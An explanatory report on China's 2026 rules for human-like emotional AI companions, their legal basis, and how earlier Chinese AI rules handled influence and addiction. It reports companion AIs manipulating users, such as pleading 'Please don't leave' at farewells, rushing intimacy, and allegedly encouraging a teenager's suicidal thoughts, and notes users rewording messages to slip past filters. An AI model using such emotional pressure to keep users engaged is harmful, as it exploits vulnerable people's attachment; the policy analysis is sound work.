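# How China Regulates Emotionally Interactive and Human-Like AI Services

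## China's internet regulator and the rise of AI companions

China's dedicated rules for AI companions, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the Measures), took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover human-like interaction services, in which AI simulates a person's traits, thinking and communication style to offer sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, wrote the first draft in 2025 and issued the final text with four other central agencies. Most duties fall on providers, the organisations that offer these services to the public. Xinhua, the state news agency, called the Measures the country's first dedicated effort to regulate such services in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

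### Companions in use

Companion apps, such as China's Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao, offer conversation with AI characters as their main product. Companies also add such characters to larger apps. In September 2024, Soul, a social and dating app where strangers meet behind avatars, introduced an "AI boyfriend" named JiangYu, whose username translates as "With-you". For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 JiangYu users between January and May 2025: 15 women and one man, aged 19 to 38. They also analysed 56 posts from the character's public profile, and Lai chatted with it daily for several months and kept a diary.

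A Soul user opens the chat with her AI boyfriend from the app's main screen. She can type, send voice messages or start a call, where a male voice answers almost instantly, with pauses, laughter and audible breaths. A bar labeled "Soulmate" fills as they exchange messages, and she can pay to fill it faster. She can also buy him gifts such as flowers or a bracelet. In a private "Love Diary", the system writes up selected exchanges from the boyfriend's point of view, and his profile has photographs and captions about his supposed daily life, such as going for a drive.

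The interviewees most valued the character's constant availability. One said that when she wrote at 2 a.m. it replied instantly, and she felt her emotions were "acknowledged" in that moment. Another, whose mother had died by suicide, talked to it about grief that the people around her could not keep supporting her through. Yet several disliked how quickly it became intimate. It called one woman "baby" from the start, and when another asked it to slow down, it replied that it was her husband. Lai and Cheon call this instant, intense affection "fast-food intimacy", and it clashed with their interviewees' expectation that closeness grows slowly. The character also had memory lapses. It once called a user by a stranger's name, and switching from text to voice could erase the context of the conversation. Soul's content filters made sex and politics hard to discuss, so users reworded their messages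 to get around the filters.

One interviewee said that if she could not find someone like the AI, she might rather not date at all. Chinese regulators later listed a similar outcome as a harm in the Measures, but this is one remark from a small group. Lai and Cheon recruited through the social platform Xiaohongshu and accepted only people who had used the feature for at least three weeks in a row. Their study is good evidence of how attachment to such a product develops and where it breaks down, but not of how common it is.

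Users can also create their own AI characters, called user-created agents, inside a larger app by giving them a name, a personality, a voice or instructions. ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, and Alibaba's, Qwen, both offered this feature until they withdrew it in July 2026. Engineers normally use "agent" to mean software that plans a task, calls on tools and carries the work through, but both kinds of agent have a role and a memory that carries over between sessions. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told the newspaper Science and Technology Daily that an assigned persona and long-term memory can produce sustained emotional interaction, and that users easily come to feel they are talking to a real person (崔, 2026, *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*).

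### How widespread the habit is

The Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to one of China's largest internet companies, surveyed 2,903 internet users aged 18 to 40. *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (经济日报, Economic Daily, 2026) reports that 94.4 per cent had heard of at least one AI social product or feature, and 98.8 per cent of those had used one, or about 93 per cent of all respondents. This is not the share of young Chinese with an AI companion, because the category is broad and its most popular items, at 62.5 per cent, were tools that help people with their social lives. A result more relevant to companionship is that 56.0 per cent chose to tell an AI, and 14.4 per cent a human being, when they had a thought that was hard to say to another person.

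The wording of that question matters because it covers only thoughts that people keep from each other. *AI陪伴* (工人日报, Workers' Daily, 2026) cites much lower figures from researchers at Fudan University and partner institutions. Of the young internet users they surveyed, 13.5 per cent confide in AI characters and 10.4 per cent confide in parents or relatives. AI still ranked ahead of the human alternative in both surveys.

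Chatting with AI seems common among students, but often shallow. *AI进入大学生社交圈* (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026) reports a China Youth Daily survey with 1,078 valid responses, mostly from university students. About 23 per cent said they often chat with AI and confide in it without reserve, and another 20 per cent share most of what is on their minds. The largest group, 34 per cent, chat occasionally and keep private matters out of it. When asked why they turn to AI, 53 per cent said it is available at any hour and 40 per cent said it does not judge them, while only 16 per cent said they had no suitable friend to talk to. One student tells a role-play app character, a forensic psychologist and criminal profiler, about doubts she would not burden friends her own age with. She regards the character as a supplement to those friends.

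Older people use these services too. The Workers' Daily interviewed a 60-year-old woman who asks an AI about her clothes by video call in the morning and was touched when it remembered that she likes the singer Teresa Teng. She also said she has gradually become less inclined to talk to people. Her account, like most of the survey answers, is self-reported. None of these figures measures emotional dependence, meaning reliance on an AI for emotional support to a degree the rules treat as harmful. They also can't show whether AI made people lonelier or whether people turned to it because they were already lonely.

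### From promotion to concern

For years the Chinese state encouraged emotionally interactive AI. 董 and 汪 (2026), two scholars at Xiamen University, trace the policy back to the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, which called for assistant products capable of emotional interaction. In its 2025 "AI Plus" policy, the State Council explicitly urged faster development of companion-type applications.

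When the CAC and its partners regulated generative AI in 2023, they cited false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as reasons, according to the official questions and answers, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Emotional harm became an official concern only later. The 2023 rules did call for preventing addiction to AI, but *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes this provision as vague and without follow-up enforcement. China already had tools for preventing addiction, with strict limits on minors' video game time and a requirement that mobile internet providers offer a restricted mode for minors, but nobody applied them to AI until the Measures.

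Singer and Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attribute much of the change to an American case. A teenager in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, a US companion app. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that her son had become deeply attached to the character and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties later settled. No incident in China had received comparable publicity, but people in Chinese policy circles often cited this one. Singer and Sheehan say this attention prompted a leading Chinese standards body to add "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, along with the products' ability to influence users' behavior.

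The Framework is guidance and imposes no duties on companies. It matters because it put dependence on the official list of AI risks three months before the CAC published a draft. Singer and Sheehan interpret the debate as showing that the Florida case caused this entry, which is plausible. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, likewise wrote that press reports of extreme incidents had added to the government's sense of urgency.

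### The draft, the final text and the official reasons

The CAC released the draft on 27 December 2025. The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) invited comments until 25 January 2026, by email or by post to its bureau for network management technology. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described heated discussion of the draft among people working on AI in China. According to the Digital Policy Alert timeline, the final version was adopted on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, which gave providers just over three months to adapt.

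The CAC gave its reasons for regulating these services in a published Q&A. According to *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026), a Beijing News report, the responsible official first described the technology's promise in spreading culture, looking after children and keeping older people company. The official then named four dangers: harm to minors' physical and mental health, effects on the security of online information, threats to citizens' lives and health, and worsening ethical problems. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) gives the same reasons in English and reports that the regulator said it wanted to balance development and security.

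That list of four does not name dependence separately, although dependence dominated press coverage of the Measures. Presumably the CAC counts it under health or ethics. The list does name information security, alongside the protection of life. Information security is the oldest concern of the CAC, which began as a regulator of online content. From the start, therefore, the Measures aim both to protect users from a kind of relationship and to keep a new channel of persuasion within the political limits that already apply to Chinese media.

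The Measures have 32 articles in four chapters, according to the complete translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Chapter 1 (Articles 1 to 5) covers the purpose, the scope and the division of responsibilities among authorities. Chapter 2 (Articles 6 to 25) begins with two articles on promoting the industry and educating the public, then sets out nearly all the duties of providers and app stores. Chapter 3 (Articles 26 to 30) covers supervision and penalties. The last two articles explain how the Measures relate to sector rules, such as those for health and finance, and when they take effect.

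### Who makes the rules, and what their rank allows

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the English names of the four agencies that signed the rules alongside the CAC: the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles consumer protection and competition. Under Article 4, the CAC coordinates and each of the others acts within its own field. The same arrangement applies in the provinces and below, where local CAC offices lead.

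Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest among Chinese rules. Administrative regulations from the State Council, the central government, rank second, followed by departmental rules from ministries and agencies of similar rank. Technical standards rank below these and fill in the detail. The Measures are a departmental rule, as the law professor Zhang Li noted in the Legal Daily (法治日报) interview *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). China has no general AI law, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes all AI regulation since 2022 as departmental rules and lesser documents based on the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

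This rank matters because, under China's Legislation Law, a ministry may not use a departmental rule to add to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or a State Council decision. That explains why the drafters named the legislation they relied on. The 2025 draft listed eight laws and regulations, while Article 1 of the final version lists four, followed by "etc."

Under Article 30 of the Measures, violations are punished under whatever higher law covers them. If none does, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order corrections. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000 in Latham & Watkins' conversion). The fine rises to at most 200,000 yuan when a violation has endangered life or health and done actual harm. These maximums match the limits the State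 Council set in 2021 for fines that a ministry creates by its own rule, so the five agencies could not have set them higher without special approval. A provider that mishandles personal data faces far larger fines under the Personal Information Protection Law. For violations that only the Measures define, such as fostering emotional dependence, the fine is trivial to a large company, and the order to stop the service is the more serious penalty.

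Much also depends on technical standards, the lowest tier of regulation. In recent years TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity and AI safety standards, has supplied the tests that the rules lack. The 2023 generative AI rules required output to respect core socialist values, the official list of national, social and personal values, but companies learned how to check for this only months later, from a TC260 document. Singer and Sheehan report that by February 2026 the committee had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the Measures, but it was not ready in time. On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute still spoke of supporting standards as a next step (郭 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has written officially sanctioned commentary on earlier AI rules, told the Economic Daily that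 the Measures so far establish only principles and a framework, and asked for numerical legal thresholds.

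## How earlier rules treated influence: recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI

Providers of AI companions already had legal duties before the Measures took effect in July 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, the CAC and its partner agencies introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. Latham & Watkins notes that the Measures supplement these rules rather than replace them, so a companion app must comply with all of them. Regulators wrote each set of rules to address a different danger, and attachment to a machine was at most a marginal concern. The example of a companion that begs its user not to log off helps show how far the older rules reach.

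### A companion that begs its user to stay

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six widely used companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Talkie. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user had not yet seen, or pleaded: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

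In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, which is bad for the company. But most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, and longer sessions help with all three. None of the six apps is a Chinese domestic app such as Xingye or Maoxiang, so the study shows that the tactic exists and works, but not how often Chinese companion apps use it.

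In a hypothetical case, two users, aged 30 and 15, each tell an AI companion at eleven at night that they are going to bed. Each companion replies that it will be lonely and asks the user to stay a little longer. The message contains no insults, political content or sexual content, and both users know that software wrote it.

### Recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms choose which video, article or product a person sees next. China's rules for them took effect on 1 March 2022. Stanford University's DigiChina project published the rules in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Regulators were concerned that platforms might steer public opinion and exploit individual users.

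On public opinion, providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6). They must display suitable content on front pages and trending lists (Article 11), and they may not manipulate rankings to influence the public (Article 14). *China's approach to regulating recommendation algorithms* criticises these demands as a possible form of censorship and adds that companies would need a lot of interpretation to decide which content counts as beneficial.

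The articles on individual users are more relevant to companions. Article 8 prohibits providers from setting up algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 17 requires providers to offer users either a version that does not use their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to delete the tags used to profile them. These duties extend to the language model behind a companion because Article 2 covers "generative or synthetic" algorithms.

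For the 30-year-old, Article 8 is the most useful provision in the older rules, but it is hard to apply. The Chinese text forbids providers to "set up" (设置) a model that "induces" (诱导) addiction. A company that instructs its characters to keep users from leaving, or trains its model to lengthen sessions, has arguably done so. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the model picked up the pleading from romantic fiction in its training data and nobody intended it. The first half of Article 8 helps because it requires providers to regularly review their models and the results of using them. A company that finds the pleading in a review and leaves it in place can no longer claim it was unintended.

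Even then, a regulator would have to connect the plea with addiction, which the rules do not define. A user who stays ten more minutes and then goes to bed has lost some sleep, but a pattern over weeks would make a stronger case than any single message.

The right to switch off personalisation helps a user who is trying to leave a companion app even less. A video app still has videos to watch after recommendations are turned off, but a companion app depends on its algorithm to hold the conversation, so switching it off amounts to leaving. A version that only ignored her personal characteristics could still send messages like "please don't go", which don't require a profile.

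The rules also single out minors and older people. Article 18 forbids providers from using recommendations to lead minors into internet addiction, or to push content to them that might encourage unsafe behaviour or harm their health. It also calls for modes suited to minors. DigiChina translates the Chinese word, 模式, as "models", but it means "modes", as in "minor mode". Article 19, on older people, was a late addition to the final text. It covers their needs when they travel, see a doctor, shop or deal with official business, and requires providers to watch for fraud, but it does not mention loneliness.

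The authorities first respond to breaches of Article 8 with warnings and orders, a pattern the Measures later followed. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can suspend updates and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (Article 31). The rules set no fine of their own for breaches of Article 18 and refer to other legislation (Article 32).

### Why providers register their algorithms

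The same rules introduced algorithm filing, which means registering an algorithm with the CAC. Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they can shape what the public thinks or move people to act together. Providers of these services must register within ten working days of starting the service. They submit details of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of the algorithm and the information they plan to make public. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office issues a filing number within 30 working days (Article 25), which the provider must display in its app (Article 26). On paper this is a registration rather than a licence, because Article 25 mentions no ground for refusal other than missing documents.

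Filing gave regulators a list of systems they had known little about. In 中国电子报 (2022), a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, the commentator Zheng Hao wrote that the rules put algorithms in a regulatory "cage". Zheng expected filing and grading to let officials supervise each type of algorithm differently, and said assessments should look for risks to ideology, social fairness and ethics, in that order. The grading criteria in Article 23 also begin with public opinion and social mobilisation. The last criterion is how far an algorithm interferes in users' behaviour, and it is the only one that fits an AI companion's begging well.

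A companion app talks to each user in private, so its pleas to a user do not mobilise the public. Its casual remarks about the news could still shift opinion across a million users, and a regulator could reasonably require a filing on that ground. Later rules on synthetic media and generative AI adopted the same trigger for filing, and none of the three sets of rules defines it. Filing has since gained practical force because app stores must check a companion app's filing status before listing it. Officials can read the company's description of its algorithm in the filed documents, but they will learn there whether the companion pleads with users late at night only if the company has looked for this and written it down.

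### Synthetic media

The rules on synthetic media, which Chinese law calls deep synthesis, took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover algorithm-generated text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes, and Article 23 explicitly includes question-and-answer dialogue. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has the English text under the title *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

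The rules on synthetic media targeted deception, especially fake news, forged faces and cloned voices. Providers and users may not produce or spread fake news (Article 6), and providers must act to dispel rumours when they find that their service has been used to spread false information (Article 11). Providers must also verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish information (Article 9). Verification makes it possible to trace whoever made a forgery, but it does little for a 15-year-old user, because a provider that checks only a phone number need not learn the user's age.

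These rules give the person imitated a say, but they give no comparable protection to the user who hears the imitation. When a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14). If the companion begs in the voice of the user's former boyfriend, the provider only has to have reminded her to ask him. Article 14 makes no provision for the dead, and if the voice were her late mother's, there would be nobody to ask.

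The synthetic media rules protect the listener mainly through labeling. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label wherever synthetic content might confuse or mislead the public, and the first item on its list is "smart dialogue" that simulates a natural person. AI companions therefore had to carry a label from January 2023. A label lets people protect themselves when they would otherwise be deceived, for instance by a forged video of an official. It does not help the two users in the example, who already know they are talking to software and are swayed by the plea anyway. The rules also have no article on addiction and do not mention minors or older people.

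### Generative AI

The CAC and six other agencies regulated generative AI through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Under Article 9, the provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content. If a companion app generates a message pleading with a user to stay, that message therefore counts legally as the company's own content. The provider cannot attribute it to the model in the way a platform can attribute a post to the user who wrote it.

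Article 4 requires respect for core socialist values and bans material such as incitement to subversion, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. A character's plea for the user to stay is none of these. The ban on false and harmful information appears in a list of content that other laws already prohibit, and applying it to a character's professed feelings would outlaw most role-play. This holds even though a line such as "I will be lonely" is arguably false, since there is little reason to think the software will miss anyone.

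A more promising clause of Article 4 prohibits providers and users from endangering other people's physical or mental health. The clause would clearly be relevant if an AI companion told a distressed user that it would die without her and she harmed herself. For an ordinary plea to keep talking at bedtime, a regulator would need evidence that the plea endangers health. Under Article 14, providers that discover illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it. This duty is useful for banned content, but it would not apply to the plea until someone had established that the plea was illegal.

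Article 10 addresses dependence in half a sentence. Providers must state who their service is for and on what occasions it should be used, guide users towards a rational understanding of the technology, and take effective measures to prevent minors from relying on it too much or becoming addicted. The inclusion of over-reliance is relevant to AI companions because a teenager can rely on one heavily without spending many hours on it. But Article 10 does not define over-reliance or specify which measures would be effective.

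The clause covers only minors, and the agencies generally loosened the rules during drafting. The accounting firm PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, compared the final text with the draft of April 2023 and found that the agencies had focused the anti-addiction duty on minors, dropped a requirement for users to register under their real names, and removed the fines. PwC read the changes as encouragement for innovation. Where no higher law applies, Article 21 now allows only warnings, public criticism, orders to correct and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. The provider therefore has no anti-addiction duty toward the 30-year-old. It must do something about the 15-year-old's reliance on the companion, but it need not know that she is 15, and it faces no fine under these rules if it does nothing.

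### Labels on AI content

The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, set out in detail how to meet the general duty to disclose synthetic content. According to *New Regulation on AI-generated Content* (Chen and Cui, 2025), the regulator wanted to help users identify fake information and to clarify providers' responsibilities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines visible labels as text, sounds or graphics that users can clearly perceive. It also defines hidden labels, which are data inside a file that record, among other things, that AI generated it and which company provided the service (Articles 3 to 5). When someone uploads such a file, platforms must check the hidden label and warn the public if it identifies the content as synthetic (Article 6).

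A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the form of the labels. In an interactive interface such as a chat window, the provider must continuously display text that contains "AI" or its Chinese equivalent together with "generated" or "synthesised" (section 5.6). The text can appear next to the messages or elsewhere on the screen, such as at the top, at the bottom or in the background. For sound, the provider can use a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. For voice assistants and similar services, the standard treats each round of conversation as a separate recording, so a companion on a voice call could give the signal in every round, although a notice on the screen is also enough.

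When the companion begs them to stay, both users see a label such as "AI-generated" on the screen. The label is accurate but changes little. The people Lai and Cheon interviewed about JiangYu had chosen a feature advertised as an "AI boyfriend" and grew attached to it anyway. A hidden label matters only when content leaves the chat as a file, which a plea to stay normally does not.

Article 9 allows a provider to supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it. The provider must first make the user's obligations clear in an agreement, and must keep records for at least six months. The exception makes sense for a designer who needs a clean image, but its wording is broad enough to cover someone using a companion service who finds that the label spoils the illusion. The drafters probably did not have that user in mind. They wrote the rules to stop synthetic content from deceiving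 the public as it circulates, and a user who asks for the label to be removed already knows the content is synthetic.

### Video games and the minor mode

China's press regulator set the strict limits on minors' video gaming, addressing addiction mainly by limiting playing time. *People's Republic of China Legal Update* (Xiao, 2021) compares the regulator's 2019 and 2021 notices. The 2019 notice let minors play for an hour and a half on weekdays and three hours a day on weekends and public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. This allowed 13.5 hours in a week without public holidays. Since 1 September 2021, companies may let minors play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, which allows three hours in a week without public holidays. The 2021 notice also ended a trial period for players who had not proved their identity.

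The regulator explained that quite a few parents had found the earlier limits on minors' gaming too lenient. It still allowed some play because some teachers and parents considered moderate gaming acceptable. Xiao infers that officials regarded any gaming by minors as a concession. Three days before the gaming notice, the CAC had published its draft on recommendation algorithms, which also banned inducing addiction, as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) records. The draft targets design that draws people in, while the gaming notice limits playing time without regulating design.

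Time limits are much easier to enforce because officials do not need to decide whether a game is manipulative or a child is addicted. In April 2023, officials in Xiamen logged in to a gaming app remotely between 10.30 and 11.05 p.m. and found that three games let an account registered to a minor play and pay. The city's cultural market enforcement team treated this as a typical breach of the time limits.

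In January 2024 the State Council extended this approach beyond games. Article 43 of its Regulations on the Protection of Minors Online requires games, live streaming, audio and video services and social networks to offer a minor mode, a restricted version for users under 18. The mode must control when and for how long minors can use the service, and which functions and content they can access. Providers must also give guardians tools to manage time, permissions and spending. Article 44 adds limits on a minor's spending per payment and per day. The list in Article 43 ends with "etc." and does not name AI companions, so the provider of a stand-alone companion app could dispute whether the article covered it. The provider of a companion inside a social app such as Soul had a weaker case, because the article names social networks.

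Article 42 is broader and applies to every provider of online products and services. Providers must not offer minors anything that induces addiction, and they must promptly change content, functions and rules that *may* cause it. For the 15-year-old, this is the strongest provision in any of the older rules, because it applies if begging users to stay may make minors addicted, without proof that she is addicted herself. The fines are also far larger because these are State Council regulations, not a departmental rule. Under Article 56, authorities can confiscate a provider's illegal income and fine it up to ten times that amount if the income is at least one million yuan, or between 100,000 and one million yuan if it is lower.

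An industry association reports that 71 per cent of minors played games for no more than three hours a week in 2025 (*游戏防沉迷进入“家庭攻坚”阶段*, Banyuetan magazine, 2025). The association presents this as a success for the limits on gaming, but it has an interest in doing so. The other 29 per cent therefore exceeded the normal weekly maximum for online games. Some of them may have played offline games, which the notice does not cover, but Xiao describes an easier way around the limits, in which children use an adult's account or buy a verified one online. *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告* (佟毕铖, 2024), a survey of rural counties, found that minors often borrowed other people's identities and that real-name checks had little effect.

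The same industry report found that games now take up less than 20 per cent of minors' online entertainment time and that their attention is moving to video and social platforms. The report does not establish that the gaming limits caused this shift, but it suggests a weakness in regulating one product at a time. A teenager who reaches the limit in a game can open another app, and AI companions had no time limit of their own until July 2026.

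A strict time limit would stop the companion from begging the 15-year-old only by ending the session. It would also cut her off while the companion was helping her with an essay or calming her after a quarrel, because the limit applies to every kind of conversation. And a plea that keeps her awake ten minutes longer can fall well within any daily limit.

### Where this leaves the adult

The 30-year-old has none of these protections. The app does not have to limit her time or notify a guardian, and Article 42 does not apply. Her best argument is still the 2022 ban on models that induce addiction, but the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, and the argument requires linking a single bedtime message to addiction, which is undefined. She can complain to the authorities about the app, but she would struggle to name the rule that the message itself broke.

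The older rules do not cover her case because the influence occurs after she has decided to leave, when the companion uses the relationship to change her mind. De Freitas and his co-authors compare saying goodbye to a companion with pressing a "close app" button. If a company hid that button, most people would recognise the trick, whereas a sad reply to "good night" looks like ordinary conversation. Article 19 of the Measures requires the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and bars it from using further conversation to hold her back.

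## Which services count as human-like emotional interaction

Article 19 helps the 30-year-old only if her app is a human-like interaction service under Article 2. That article applies to anyone who uses AI to provide the public in mainland China with sustained emotional interaction that simulates a natural person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style. Its second paragraph includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio, video and similar forms. Its third paragraph excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, research and similar services if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

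### The elements of the definition

The words "AI technology" exclude very little. The Measures do not define AI, but they do not cover a person who chats with lonely strangers for a fee, and they probably do not cover a romance game whose writers scripted every line.

The service must also be open to the public in mainland China. Geopolitechs noted that the 2025 draft, which had the same condition, did not cover a company's internal tools or products for overseas users.

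The simulation element combines personality, thinking and communication style, so a company could argue that its dry, neutral assistant falls outside the definition because it has no personality. However, Singer and Sheehan observe that one could describe nearly every public chatbot as imitating the way people think and communicate. Virtual pets are harder to classify because the final text refers to a "natural person" where the draft had "human". Regardless of its appearance, a talking cat that asks about its owner's day arguably simulates a person, while a digital cat that only purrs does not.

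Classification therefore depends mostly on "sustained emotional interaction". The Measures give care, companionship and support as examples of the emotional part but do not define it. The word for "sustained", 持续性, is also ambiguous. It could mean one unbroken conversation, as the translation "continuous" might suggest in *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026), an English report on the Hunan provincial government's website. It could also mean a relationship that continues over time. The second reading is more natural because Article 18 uses a different word, 连续, for the unbroken use that triggers a reminder after two hours. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段志超, 王雨婷 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, also takes the second reading, distinguishing long-term emotional companionship from a single exchange with a customer service bot. The Measures give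 no number of days or sessions, so it is unclear how to treat someone who talks to an AI for four hours after a funeral and never returns.

Continuity matters because influence can build up. Chen Zihan, writing in the Legal Daily (法治日报), argues that individual messages may each comply with the rules and still add up to emotional manipulation. Regulators who inspect only the messages would miss this, so Chen wants them to examine the product's design and purpose. Ma Yufei writes in the same newspaper that a system's memory gradually accumulates a user's preferences, secrets and emotional weak points, and that a later review of content will rarely reveal how the system uses them. The argument is convincing for dependence and manipulation, but less so for self-harm, because a chatbot can encourage suicide in a single conversation. If that conversation falls outside the Measures, the 2023 rules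 on generative AI still prohibit endangering the user's health, but the Measures' detailed duties to intervene do not apply.

### Why the draft could have covered almost every chatbot

The 2025 draft applied to products or services that simulated human traits, thinking and style and interacted emotionally with people. It did not contain the word "sustained" and listed no exclusions. Most chatbots will respond emotionally when prompted, so an office assistant that answered "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" to a tired employee could have qualified.

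Other articles of the draft support this broad reading because they used a narrower, undefined term, "emotional companionship service". Only providers of such services needed a guardian's consent to serve minors (Article 12) or had to offer an easy way to exit (Article 18). The drafters would not have needed this term if the whole draft had covered only companionship services.

Singer and Sheehan nevertheless doubted that the CAC wanted to regulate every chatbot so strictly. The draft required providers to get a user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations. Almost all Chinese AI companies relied on such data, and the CAC had spent three years making compliance easier to avoid holding the industry back. They expected the regulator to seek a compromise, perhaps by regulating a type of behaviour instead of a category of product.

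The final text narrowed the definition and dropped the term "emotional companionship service", so fewer services fall under the Measures. Every service they cover must let users leave easily.

The list of exclusions changes less than it seems to, because a service without sustained emotional interaction would fall outside the first paragraph anyway. It mainly reassures makers of work tools and teaching software that they are not the intended target, and gives them an argument if an official disagrees. A company cannot use the exclusions to avoid the rules just by relabelling its service. When reporters tested the companion app MoMood in July 2026, users under 18 could choose only English practice or emotional counselling, both of which the app presented as "knowledge" agents. Emotional support is one of Article 2's examples, so a counselling agent that keeps up a relationship with its user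 is covered however the app labels it.

### Proposals for a sharper line

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of the standards committee TC260, proposed a test while the draft was still under revision. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, Hong looks for three things:

- The AI can recognise emotions, and this capability is active.
- What it recognises affects its output.
- It has a "structured empathetic style".

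A dialogue that meets any two of these criteria counts as emotional interaction. The test concerns how a system behaves, so a company cannot avoid it by calling a companion an assistant. But this threshold is easy to meet, because any system that meets the output criterion by changing its replies with the user's mood must also meet the recognition criterion. A customer service bot that detects a caller's anger and apologises would count, whatever its style. Testers would also struggle to tell whether recognition is "active" in a modern language model, which infers mood from the words without a separate emotion detector that an engineer could switch off.

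Hong's test classifies dialogues, but many duties in the Measures apply to whole services. A provider must collect an emergency contact when a user registers (Article 12) and carry out a safety assessment, a written evaluation for the provincial CAC office, when it launches a human-like function (Article 22). It cannot wait to see whether a particular conversation turns emotional. The test also doesn't cover whether an interaction continues over time, which made sense for a draft that lacked the word "sustained". The final text includes that word, so the test could settle at most whether an interaction is emotional.

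Zhang Linghan, the law professor who called for numerical thresholds, told Southern Metropolis Daily that continuity over time separates emotional companionship from productive work (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 林, 彭 and 冯, 2026). In her view, tools that look up information or write documents were never within the scope of the Measures. She worried that a work tool could acquire "emotional memory" without the user's knowledge and drift into companionship, which she said would break the rules. She thought platforms had closed their user-created agents because they could not check each one for this.

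"Emotional memory" is Zhang's phrase and does not appear in the Measures, but it describes a feature that engineers can look for. An assistant might store a user's preference for short tables. It might also store that she cries when she mentions her father and that jokes calm her down. Only the second note helps it resume an emotional relationship. A provider may add such a feature, but it breaks the rules if it ignores the duties that come with it, starting with the safety assessment.

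董 and 汪 consider the definition too vague even in its final form. They distinguish functional interaction, which serves to complete a task or pass on information, from emotional interaction, which serves to build or maintain a bond. If regulators blur the two, they argue, low-risk services will bear needless costs and officials will have less time for the dangerous ones. They suggest four signs of emotional interaction, not all of which need be present:

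- The exchanges with the same user continue over many rounds.
- The replies draw on that user's history or preferences.
- The conversation goes beyond the task into comfort or companionship.
- The service mainly aims at something like a human relationship.

The two scholars would rewrite Article 2 to cover services whose main function or feature is to establish, maintain or strengthen a sustained emotional relationship. They would add examples, such as AI pets and simulated relatives, and exclude functional tools outright. They draw on two American state laws. The criteria are an ongoing relationship in California's law, and personalised memory, unprompted emotional questions from the AI and sustained dialogue in New York's. These are more concrete than Article 2, but Singer and Sheehan find both laws ambiguous about general chatbots that people use for company, so borrowing from them would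 not settle whether those chatbots are covered, which is the hardest case.

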